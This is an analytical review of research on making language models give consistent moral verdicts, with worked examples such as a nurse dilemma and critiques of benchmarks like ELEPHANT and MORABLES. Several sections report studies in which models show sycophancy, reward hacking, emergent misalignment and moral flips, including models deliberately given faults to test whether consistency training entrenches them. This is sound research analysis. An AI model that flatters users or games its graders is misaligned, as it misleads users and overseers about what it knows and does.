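| The answer to a neutral phrasing | Whatever the model gives there | The neutral phrasing has no pull of its own |
| The average of the two | 50% | The two wordings distort equally, in opposite directions |
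| A human label | 0% or 100% | The person who labelled the case is right |
| Abstention | No verdict | The case really is open |

The symmetric loss doesn't avoid the choice, even though it treats both wordings alike. In the nurse case, the approval rates would probably meet at 50%. But if they started at 90% and 40%, and training could adjust the two answers separately in small steps, they would meet at roughly 75%, not at their average of 65%, because a confident answer moves more slowly than an uncertain one. The wording that makes the model more confident would have more influence on the result, whether or not that confidence is justified. In a real network the two answers share weights, so the meeting point is harder to predict.

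A neutral phrasing could ask "What should the nurse do?" and let the model answer in its own words. This avoids "yes" and "no" and resembles what users type. However, the story can still favour one side, and the model's answer may be wrong. A developer should at least check that several neutral phrasings lead to the same verdict before training on any of them.

Averaging over balanced forms cancels some of the bias, but users may still get inconsistent answers. If the model approves 50% of the time under both wordings, its consistency loss is zero, yet two people who each ask once will get opposite verdicts half the time. That is barely better than before training, when answers to the two wordings disagreed 52% of the time. Training on the majority verdict would make the answers steadier, but in a near-tie the majority can depend on a few samples.

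Human labels add information the model may lack, and the model can also learn from them which facts should change a verdict. They also prevent collapse, as the correct answers did in the X-ray study. But annotators disagree about hard cases, and wording affects their judgment too. Whoever labels the nurse case should see both wordings, and the developer should record how much the annotators disagreed instead of keeping only the most common label.

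Abstention suits cases where the balanced forms come out near 50% or where annotators split evenly. The training target for these cases could be a two-sided answer. This risks another collapse, because a model that never gives a verdict is perfectly consistent. The training set therefore also needs many clear cases with definite verdicts as targets.

A mixture is probably the best policy. The developer can use the model's own verdict where balanced and neutral forms of the prompt agree, have people check a sample of those verdicts, and train the model to abstain where the forms conflict and people are divided. The developer still has to make moral choices, such as how divided people must be before the model should abstain, but makes them openly.

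The choice of what to alter also affects what the model learns to ignore. If a training pair adds "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" to a story and requires the same verdict, the model learns to ignore what other people think, even when their criticism is good evidence. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to disregard irrelevant information may learn to disregard too much.

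### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also take the targets from a more consistent model. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4 in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. GPT-4 wrote four paraphrases of each question, answered them, and shortened its answers to a word or two. For each paraphrase, it then chose the best option from those short answers and the known correct one. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on the results.

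The consistency score comes from a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies another. On questions about common misconceptions, retraining all of Llama 3's weights with the guided data raised its score from 0.216 to 0.531. Doing the same without the guided data raised it to 0.501, so most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on the subject. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, the score was 0.236 without the guided data and 0.270 with it.

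Llama 2's accuracy also rose slightly, from 49.9% before training to 52.3% after LoRA alone and 53.1% with the guided data. The share of paraphrase pairs with two correct answers rose from 32.6% to 34.7%, so the improvement was small but not only stylistic. Retraining all the weights improved consistency on three other sets of questions, while LoRA mostly didn't. Scores on a benchmark of school maths problems fell noticeably.

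*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, a paper by a rival team, reports that an adapted version of this method lowered judged consistency on one set of open-ended questions from 62.8% to 45.7%, and judged accuracy from 74% to 55.3%. The method wasn't designed for retrieval or long answers, so this may not be a fair test.

Copying a stronger model on moral questions leaves the choice of target verdict to that model. The smaller model learns the larger one's verdicts along with its biases, of which strong models have many. Cheung and colleagues found amplified omission bias in models including GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The method's last step also depends on the correct answer being on the list, but in a moral case the larger model would only be choosing among its own opinions.

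### Labels that predict one another

All of these methods compare versions of one question at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) instead looks for a coherent set of labels for a whole collection of questions, without human labels or a trusted prompt. The method is intended for tasks that are too hard for people to judge reliably.

Suppose the collection contains these statements, and the model has to label each one true or false:

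- It is acceptable for the nurse to tell the sister.
- It is wrong for the nurse to tell the sister.
- It is acceptable for the nurse to tell the brother.
- It is acceptable for the nurse to tell a neighbour.

A set of labels scores well if the model can guess each label from all the others, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. If the sister may know and the neighbour may not, the model can probably guess that the brother may know too. The set loses points for contradictions, such as calling the first two statements both true. The full score is:

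U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradiction check is necessary because predictability alone rewards giving every statement the same label.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't, but less often as the search goes on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

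Models trained this way did as well as models trained on the correct answers when tested on maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, a task closer to ethics. Wen and colleagues also used the method in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

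The method can only find a concept that the model already has and treats as relevant. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The model picked the poem this reader preferred no more often than chance.

Moral questions pose a different problem because several concepts may fit. Someone who puts relatives' safety first would accept telling the sister and the brother but not the neighbour, while someone who puts confidentiality first would reject all three. Both sets of labels are consistent and easy to predict. The search would settle on whichever set the model predicts more easily. That set might be easier to predict because it is more common in the training text or because it is simpler, but neither is a good reason to prefer a moral view.

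The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain when such methods work. It shows that a model can improve itself by making its behaviour more coherent if it is already a good approximation of the process that produced the data. That process follows the rules of arithmetic when the data are arithmetic, but for moral verdicts it is presumably human opinion, so success would mean reproducing what people tend to say, including their shared mistakes.

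*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) finds that methods without labels are easily misled by conspicuous features unrelated to truth, and are often overconfident on moral and other value questions. It tested prompting and methods that read a model's activations, so fine-tuning may behave somewhat differently. The paper adds that failures in real use could go unnoticed without correct labels.

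The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless considers this a promising direction for tasks where the truth is hard to measure. Its research agenda, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, lists an open question that matters for moral coherence, which is whether making a model consistent on a limited set of questions makes it consistent in general. A claim in arithmetic has obvious related claims, such as its negation, but the nurse's case has to fit with verdicts about doctors, lawyers, friends and other kinds of secrets, and someone or something has to find those cases before training can include them.

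### Moral dilemmas and translations

Nearly all of the evidence for consistency training comes from questions with a correct answer. The X-ray study used medical findings, the sycophancy experiments used exam questions, and the retrieval and GPT-4 studies used mostly trivia and other factual questions. Wen and colleagues' comparison of helpful and harmless replies comes closest to a moral judgment, but it measured agreement with human raters, not whether the model gave the same verdict on a reworded dilemma. None of these experiments trained a model on a moral dilemma told in two ways or in two languages. The results make it likely that fine-tuning can reduce moral flips, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, but they give little indication of which verdict the model would settle on.

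The same methods could be applied across languages, with an English case as the clean prompt and its Hindi translation as the altered one. The target would be the model's English answer translated into Hindi, or just the number of the option it chose. One reason to treat English as the clean version is that the models Farid and colleagues tested agreed with speakers' judgments much better in English than in Hindi. The training could still erase a legitimate response to local norms, but naming the setting in both versions reduces that risk, because the norms of the place are then relevant to the English answer too.

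Translation also affects the choice of method. Activation training would have almost nothing to match, because the two prompts share hardly any text. On-policy training could work, but a teacher given an English prompt would score every Hindi word low and push the student toward replying in English, unless the teacher's prompt also included an instruction to answer in Hindi. Bias-augmented training with numbered options is the simplest method to try first, provided that the developer also varies the order of the options so that the model learns to match the verdict and not the number.

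## Rewarding a model for good moral arguments

Consistency training requires someone to choose a target verdict for every case. Another approach rewards good arguments without specifying a verdict, in the hope that a model that argues better will also judge better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. After training, the model's verdicts depended much less on the order of the options, but most other measures stayed about the same or got worse.

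### Dilemmas without a compromise

A model can sidestep a loosely written dilemma by proposing a compromise. In the nurse case, it could suggest that the patient tell her sister herself, and a judge might reward this even though it leaves the hard question unanswered. The researchers wanted cases that rule out such compromises, so they drew on four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*.

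A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, read the novels in pieces and extracted 185 conflicts between two duties. It also translated each conflict into logical formulas: a premise P that describes the situation, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checked three things:

- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
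- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all hold.

In the nurse case, D₁ might be "the sister learns of the risk" and D₂ "the nurse keeps the secret". Both can hold if the patient tells her sister, so the case would fail the third check. It would pass if P also included the statement that nobody except the nurse will ever tell her. Of the 185 conflicts, 156 passed.

The solver checks only the formulas, so a good dilemma can fail if its story is translated badly. One example in the extraction prompt, in which a man steals bread for a starving child, would fail because the premise already includes the theft, which contradicts the duty not to steal. The formulas also treat both duties as absolute. The researchers acknowledge that the formulas have no way to express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. Many dilemmas depend on that kind of ranking.

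### A tournament of eight arguments

The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics (which stresses relationships and dependence) and social contract theory (which asks what rules people could agree to). That gave 780 prompts, each telling the model to resolve the dilemma strictly within one theory. For each prompt, training went through these steps:

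1. The model writes eight answers, each consisting of some reasoning followed by a visible argument.
2. The same model compares the answers in pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it judges every pair in both orders, for 56 comparisons.
3. In each comparison, it works through 15 criteria covering logic, persuasiveness and reasonableness, and then picks the better argument overall.
4. An argument wins if the model prefers it in both orders. If the preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
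5. A statistical model turns the wins and ties into a strength score for each answer, and training makes the stronger answers more likely.

If sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of two answers, the statistical model assumes that:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ))

The constant ν is greater than 1, which allows ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%. The researchers subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that are longer than others in the group, then reward each answer by how far its score exceeds the average of the other seven.

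Preferences that change with the order of the arguments count as ties, so an argument can't earn a reward just for being presented first. But this rule applies to the model's preferences between arguments, not to its verdicts on dilemmas. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model gives the same verdict when the options are reversed, or on whether its verdicts fit together, so any gain in the consistency of its verdicts is a side effect. For example, a utilitarian argument for stealing the bread and a Kantian argument against it could each win their own tournament.

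Before training, the researchers compared the model's preferences with human ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. When the model preferred the same argument regardless of which was shown first, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, almost as often as the 31B model (80.4%). However, its preference changed with the order in 29.9% of the pairs.

### Fewer order flips, but little else improved

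The model went through the dilemmas twice, and the researchers then tested it on three existing benchmarks. They used MoralChoice to check whether its verdicts stayed the same when the options were reversed, ELEPHANT to measure how it treated people asking for advice, and MORABLES to test whether it could pick the moral of a fable. The last two columns of the table show results for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt.

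| Measure | Before training | After training | Targeted examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flips, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Order flips, clear cases | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
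| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% | not compared | not compared |

Training cut order flips on ambiguous cases by more than half and made the advice far more direct. The model also recognised slightly more of the ambiguous cases as ambiguous (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so these changes didn't come from overlooking moral conflict. But it still judged both narrators of the same quarrel not at fault almost as often as before. It also became somewhat more likely to accept the user's framing, meaning that it answered within the user's premises without questioning them.

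The drop in order flips is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated in the same order. The researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the original 14.3% was probably random variation. That variation would shrink if training simply made the model favor one side of each case more strongly.

The gain also didn't carry over to judging arguments. After training, the model's preference between two arguments changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. Consistency under reordering can therefore differ between tasks, so a developer who trains a model for one task should measure its consistency again on every other.

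### Learning to write "must"

The researchers compared the model's answers to each prompt on its first and second pass to see how the reward had changed the writing. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more frequent, depending on the theory. "Because" became rarer, and the model shifted from giving reasons for a claim to deriving obligations from it. Early in training, when answering a prompt about state execution, it explained that a person has dignity because a person is a rational agent. In a later answer to the same prompt, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

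Much of the increase goes along with answer length, which grew from an average of 780 words to 1,078. The rise in "must" and "should" was 1.01 standard deviations before adjusting for length and 0.26 after. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under four of the five theories, so the researchers describe the new style as decisive rather than dogmatic.

The style matches what the judge rewarded. Among the features that changed in every training run, "must" and "should" were the most strongly linked to higher reward. The model became more emphatic, but its Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand in answers to the Kantian prompts. A variant trained on invented dilemmas picked up most of the same style, which suggests that the style came from the judge rather than from Victor Hugo's writing.

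The researchers checked the judge only on arguments written by people, and nobody rated the trained model's arguments. Those arguments may be better, or the judge, which shares the model's weights, may just score them higher. If they aren't better, the disappointing results are weak evidence about whether good arguments lead to good judgments.

### Four examples instead of training

Worked examples in the prompt reduced order flips more than training did and required almost no resources. The researchers chose targeted examples separately for each benchmark. Those for MoralChoice addressed changes in how the question is presented, and those for ELEPHANT addressed sycophancy. The 2.1% and 26.8% results therefore come from different prompts, and the study doesn't show that one prompt can achieve both. The trained model got no benchmark-specific help, so the comparison favours the examples.

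The examples also had drawbacks. With the targeted examples, the model called 32 of the 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. With random examples, it called 103 clear cases irresolvable and accepted the framing in 81.4% of posts, yet order flips on ambiguous cases still fell to 4.3%. The random examples weren't chosen to improve anything, so this result is the study's best evidence that a model can become less sensitive to order for reasons unrelated to better judgment.

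The targeted examples also cut the share of replies that validated the user's feelings or perspective from 98.1% to 3.7%. ELEPHANT counts this as an improvement, but the advice may just have become cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a model write 200 deliberately cold replies to ELEPHANT prompts. ELEPHANT's scorer flagged only 2.5% of them for validation, but 56.5% failed a separate test of whether a reply responds properly to what the user has shared. One user had found compromising emails after a sudden death in the family, and the reply was a string of orders that ignored the grief.

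Anyone who only needs steadier verdicts under reordering should try examples before training, and should check how the examples affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

### How far the conclusion holds

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can make a model more consistent under reordering without improving its moral judgment. They trained one small model on 156 dilemmas and ran each version of the training only once. Their confidence intervals therefore show how much results vary between test questions, not between training runs.

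Two variants of the main run make it less likely that its results were a fluke. The main run applied the reward only to the visible answer. One variant also applied it to the reasoning, and the other used the invented dilemmas. Both reduced order flips by about as much as the main run, to within about a point, and were more sycophantic than it, by 3.7 and 4.6 points. However, all three runs started from the same model and used the same kind of self-judging. A larger model might give itself a more useful reward, since the 31B judge failed to pick a winner in only 10.7% of the human-written pairs, compared with 33.5% for the small judge.

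The training prompts also presented dilemmas from novels and included no users who hoped to be told they were right, so it isn't surprising that the model didn't learn to resist such users. Training on prompts from both sides of the same quarrel would be a fairer test of whether rewarding arguments can reduce sycophancy.

A deeper problem is that the researchers count moral sycophancy as a measure of validity, when it is another kind of consistency. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that favouring both of two opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgments. The flat sycophancy result therefore shows that consistency improved across option orders but not across narrators.

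The sycophancy score has errors too. In the published version of the benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite each post from the other party's side and allowed only two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, which can make a lenient model look sycophantic. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that excluding those posts lowered the measured rate by 13 points.

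These errors make the figure of about 45% more doubtful than the finding that training barely changed it, because the model judged the same posts before and after training. Even if the whole 1.3-point drop came from the 48% of posts that were faithful, the drop among those posts would be less than three points.

The rise in framing acceptance is harder to interpret. Acceptance rose from 5.2% to 7.5% when the small model scored its own replies, and from 54.3% to 58.6% when the 31B model scored the same replies. The direction is credible because both judges found it, but their rates differ roughly tenfold, so they are clearly applying different standards.

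Accepting a user's framing isn't always a mistake, either, because the user's premises may be true. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model answer 50 prompts in five styles, telling it each time to reach the conclusion the evidence supported. ELEPHANT's scorer flagged 70% to 96% of these replies for accepting the framing, depending on the style, and 96% of replies that simply flattered the user. Some of the additional replies that accepted the framing after training could therefore be sound advice. Cheng and colleagues leave open what ideal behaviour would be.

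The fables in MORABLES come with reference answers, and the researchers call it their only benchmark with unambiguous normative correctness. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward, and the wolf replies that she should be grateful to have got her head out unharmed. The expected moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked", and one of the four wrong options is "Desperation can turn foes into allies". Choosing the right moral is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what somebody ought to do.

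Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) report in *MORABLES* that their own annotators found some fables ambiguous. At least one answer option needed replacing in 152 of the 709 fables, and the researchers updated morals that reflected outdated values. The best models contradicted their own answers in roughly 20% of cases when the question was put in another form. The trained model's drop of 3.1 points, or about 22 fables, is too large to be explained by chance in which fables were chosen, but it is weak evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse.

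The study therefore provides good evidence that a model can have far fewer order flips and still be just as sycophantic as before and no better on other tests. It can't establish that moral judgment as a whole failed to improve. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on whatever premise is easiest to find, which is usually the one in the prompt. That would explain why decisiveness and framing acceptance both rose, but the researchers haven't tested whether the two rise together during training.

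### Rewarding the verdicts of one theory

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) rewards the verdict directly. The developer chooses an ethical theory, and the model earns points for reaching the verdicts that theory implies. This method aims to make the model's verdicts consistent with a principle across different cases, which the tournament never rewarded.

For 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4 reason from utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics in turn and record the action each theory favoured. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory. An answer earned 3 points if its decision matched the theory, lost 1 if it didn't, and lost 3 if the decision was unclear. Each word from a list associated with the theory added 0.3 points, up to 2 points in total.

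A response that uses the right words but reaches the wrong decision therefore earns at most 1 point, less than one that reaches the correct decision without them. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning supports the decision, so a model can earn the bonus by mentioning duties and obligations even if it reached its decision in some other way.

An and Du trained on 119 scenarios where the three theories disagreed and tested on 50 others, without naming any theory in the test prompt. Their main result is an alignment score:

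score for theory f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ)

In this formula, s_f is the fraction of theory f's favoured actions that the model chose, and the sum runs over all three theories. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue-ethics score started at 0.586 and never improved.

These scores exaggerate the differences between theories. If τ is 0.1 and a model's choices match one theory 70% of the time and the other two 50% of the time, the first theory scores 0.79. The reported figures are possible only if τ is below about 0.24, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean 96% of the verdicts were utilitarian. An and Du also report the best score on the test scenarios from any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined, so a developer without those test scenarios might have ended up with a worse model.

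Still, the utilitarian shift is large, and it appeared on scenarios outside the training set. What the model learned is less clear. Deontology favoured the first of the two listed actions in 74.7% of the labelled scenarios, so a model that had only learned to choose the first action could appear to follow deontology. Reversing the order of the actions would help to distinguish these explanations.

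The model also learned Claude's reading of each theory. In one scenario, a wounded enemy can't fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the labels for the other two theories are to spare him. But a utilitarian who considers what happens to prisoners and the wounded once armies adopt that practice might well spare him too.

### Whether the training survives an assigned role

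Companies and users often give a chatbot a persona to play, and some personas push it to set moral concerns aside. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) asked whether moral rewards make a model's choices resistant to such personas.

Singh trained models with up to 27 billion parameters on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and exploiting each other. One reward scored the model's actions. For the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's reasoning, including whether it followed duty-based ethics and supported the chosen action. The second reward targets consistency between principle, reasoning and action within one answer, but Singh tested whether the model still made ethical choices in short stories once it had a persona.

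Both rewards greatly reduced how much personas worsened the largest model's choices. The smaller models mostly improved too, but those results were less certain. Random rewards didn't help, even when training included personas, so neither exposure to personas nor extra training explains the gain. But this control doesn't show that the reward's moral content was responsible. The model may have learned Claude's general preferences, and nobody checked Claude's scores against human judgments.

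The model still did poorly when playing named fictional characters. Part of this may be a problem with the test, because a persona can change the question from what someone should do to what the character would do, and a model can answer the second question without changing its moral views, as an actor does when she plays a villain. Asking the model for its own verdict after the scene would show whether the role had affected its judgment or only its performance.

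The largest model also lost about 11 points of accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral questions with reference answers. Singh traced the loss to changed answers rather than unreadable ones. Because the questions called for a yes or a no, a stronger tendency to choose one of those words could explain part of the loss. Testing the model on balanced forms of the same questions would show how much.

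## Finding out what the training made coherent

A developer who trains a model on reworded dilemmas and sees its flip rate fall still doesn't know what has changed. Suppose every training pair swapped "Is it acceptable?" for "Is it wrong?", as in the nurse case, and the flip rate on new pairs of this kind falls from 25% to 5%. Any of these results would produce the same score:

- The model gives matching verdicts when the question swaps those two words, but still changes its verdict when someone else tells the story or the options come in another order.
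- Its verdicts also match across kinds of variation that the training never included.
- Its verdicts on different cases fit together too. It treats the sister and the brother alike, and the principle it states for one case covers the other.

The result of the DeepMind experiment with argument tournaments was close to the narrowest of these. The model had far fewer order flips but sided with both narrators of a quarrel almost as often as before.

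Matching verdicts are also weak evidence about the commitments behind them. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models and two groups of people judge a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character in the same order as people did, but rated whistleblowers as having more desire to help and less self-interest or hostility. For four of the models, ratings of competitive motives were also less closely related to ratings of moral character than they were for people.

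A model's reasons can be consistent without explaining its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorted models' explanations by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All the models reasoned at much the same stage whatever the dilemma. The paper calls this consistency "near-robotic" and unlike how people reason. Yet some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage actions.

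### Training models that already have a fault

Consistency training usually takes its targets from the model's own outputs, so it could reinforce whatever is already wrong with them. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute by giving models a fault on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 models with one of four faults:

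- Sycophancy. About 20 arithmetic examples taught the model to confirm a user's correct answer. The test was whether it also confirmed wrong ones, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).
- Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. A model might write code that passes only the known test cases.
- Emergent misalignment. Training on risky financial advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.
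- A spurious correlation. The model learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned "ambiance".

The researchers then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. Two were the bias-augmented and activation methods that Irpan and colleagues compared. The other five had the faulty model answer new prompts, then selected, filtered, revised or scored its answers and fine-tuned the model on the result. One of these drew three answers and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another kept an answer only if it matched what the model said when reasoning step by step or replying in a structured format.

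The table shows the share of all runs in which the fault became less common, then the average change in percentage points for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Five answer-based methods | Activation | Bias-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
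| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training may also affect a model's other behaviour. Africa and Mani conclude that it tends to suppress reward hacking and emergent misalignment but amplify sycophancy.

The significance tests overstate how secure the sycophancy result is, because they treat every run as independent when the 174 sycophancy runs started from at most 27 faulty models. Llama-3.1-8B also accounts for nearly all of the average increase under the five answer-based methods. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, so the other four base models behind the +4.2 average must have risen by less than one point each on average. The runs counted as not reducing sycophancy include those that left it unchanged, and sycophancy already averaged 78% before the consistency training, which left some models little room to get worse. The training usually failed to remove sycophancy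 and made one model much more sycophantic, so "entrench", the word in the paper's title, is safer than "amplify".

The large drops in reward hacking under the activation and bias-augmented methods may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that has lost its abilities can't game a test. After this training, the models scored about 28% and 26% on a general-knowledge exam where guessing gets 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. The paper's breakdown of exam scores by base model doesn't match these averages, so the averages need confirming.

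Irpan and colleagues found that the same two methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting model. An ordinary model's answers to clean prompts are mostly free of sycophancy and make good training targets, while their faulty models' answers often contained the fault. This explanation doesn't fit their example very well, because its clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. A loss of arithmetic ability could also explain the result, since a model that can't do the arithmetic can't correct the user.

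In moral advice, however, a clean prompt can easily be biased itself. If it is one flatmate's account of a quarrel, the saved answer may already take that flatmate's side, and training will then produce the same one-sided verdict for every rewording of the account.

### How selecting answers can spread a fault

Many consistency methods draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, which might be the model's confidence or another model's rating. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are never less likely to have a given fault, the selected answer is at least as likely to have it as a randomly drawn one, and drawing more answers never lowers that probability. If higher-scoring answers are never more likely to have the fault, the reverse is true.

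The proof depends on the highest of k scores tending to be higher than a single score:

P(highest of k scores ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)ᵏ

Drawing more answers therefore moves the selection toward the top of the range, and the result depends on how common the fault is there.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic. If sycophantic answers always score highest, the best of three is sycophantic whenever at least one of the three is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If they always score lowest, the best of three is sycophantic only when all three are, which happens with probability 0.3³, or 3%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 30%.

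A weaker link has a much smaller effect. Suppose half of the answers score high and half score low, and that 35% of the high-scoring ones are sycophantic compared with 25% of the others. The best of three will be a high-scoring answer seven times out of eight, so 34% of the selected answers will be sycophantic. Drawing more answers could not raise the rate above 35%.

The theorem describes the answers chosen for training, not the model that results from training on them. It still gives developers a check that takes little work. They can sample a few hundred answers to moral questions, have people mark those that unfairly favour the narrator, and see whether the marked answers score higher than the rest.

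Africa and Mani made this comparison for the faults they studied and found mostly weak links between score and fault rate. They sorted answers into ten groups by score, and the rate of a fault usually varied by less than ten points across the groups, so selection could hardly have caused the larger changes.

### What the control runs add

Africa and Mani ran several ablations, repeating an experiment with one part removed or changed. In one, they varied the number of answers drawn per prompt from 1 to 16, using Llama-3.1-8B with reward hacking. Drawing a single answer, which leaves nothing to select from, worked about as well as or better than drawing more. When the model scored its own answers, reward hacking fell by 22.0% with one answer per prompt and not at all with eight.

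Africa and Mani also fine-tuned four faulty models on the models' own most probable answers, without scoring, filtering or revising them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods. So most of that benefit probably came from further training on self-generated answers rather than from making the answers agree. They suggest that the overall mix of training answers matters more than which candidate answer is selected, but they don't have a full causal explanation.

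Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in this control, while four of the five answer-based methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. The researchers infer that selecting or revising answers causes the increase. However, only one of those methods differed significantly from the control, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Results were similar when the researchers used a separate reward model to choose the answers. Sycophancy fell in just 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was only 1.5 points.

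Two other comparisons matter more to anyone planning such training:

- Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the plain version of Llama-3.1-8B but changed by −0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Most developers of moral consistency training would start from a model of the second sort.
- Reward hacking usually fell in the smaller models, but in the two 70-billion-parameter models it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Each method ran only once per model. Even so, a test on a small model is a poor guide to what will happen in a large one.

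Africa and Mani explain the difference between the faults by arguing that consistency training removes behaviour that varies from answer to answer and keeps behaviour that is stable. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. The training answers from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this compares two models rather than one model across different prompts, and questions about greatest common divisors would produce similar answers anyway. The faults' starting rates don't explain the difference between the faults, because reward hacking began at 76%, nearly the same rate as sycophancy.

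None of the four faults was a moral verdict. If the explanation also applies to moral verdicts, consistency training is least likely to remove faults like a steady habit of siding with the narrator.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Training a model to give the same answer more often can also leave it unresponsive to the facts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) measured this unresponsiveness in models that had received no special consistency training. They changed the meaning of 30 one-sentence moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. 374 people rated either the original or the altered sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both sets ten times.

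| Change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Giving someone a coat when it was *cold* → *warm* | 3.1 → 1.4 | 3.0 → 3.5 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair *across* → *into* a busy intersection | 3.3 → 1.8 | 3.8 → 3.6 |

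Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. The models' ratings moved less, by 1.25 points for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama 3.1, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. A tester who mistook these pairs for harmless paraphrases would have judged GPT-4o-mini the most consistent of the four. On the original sentences alone, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99.

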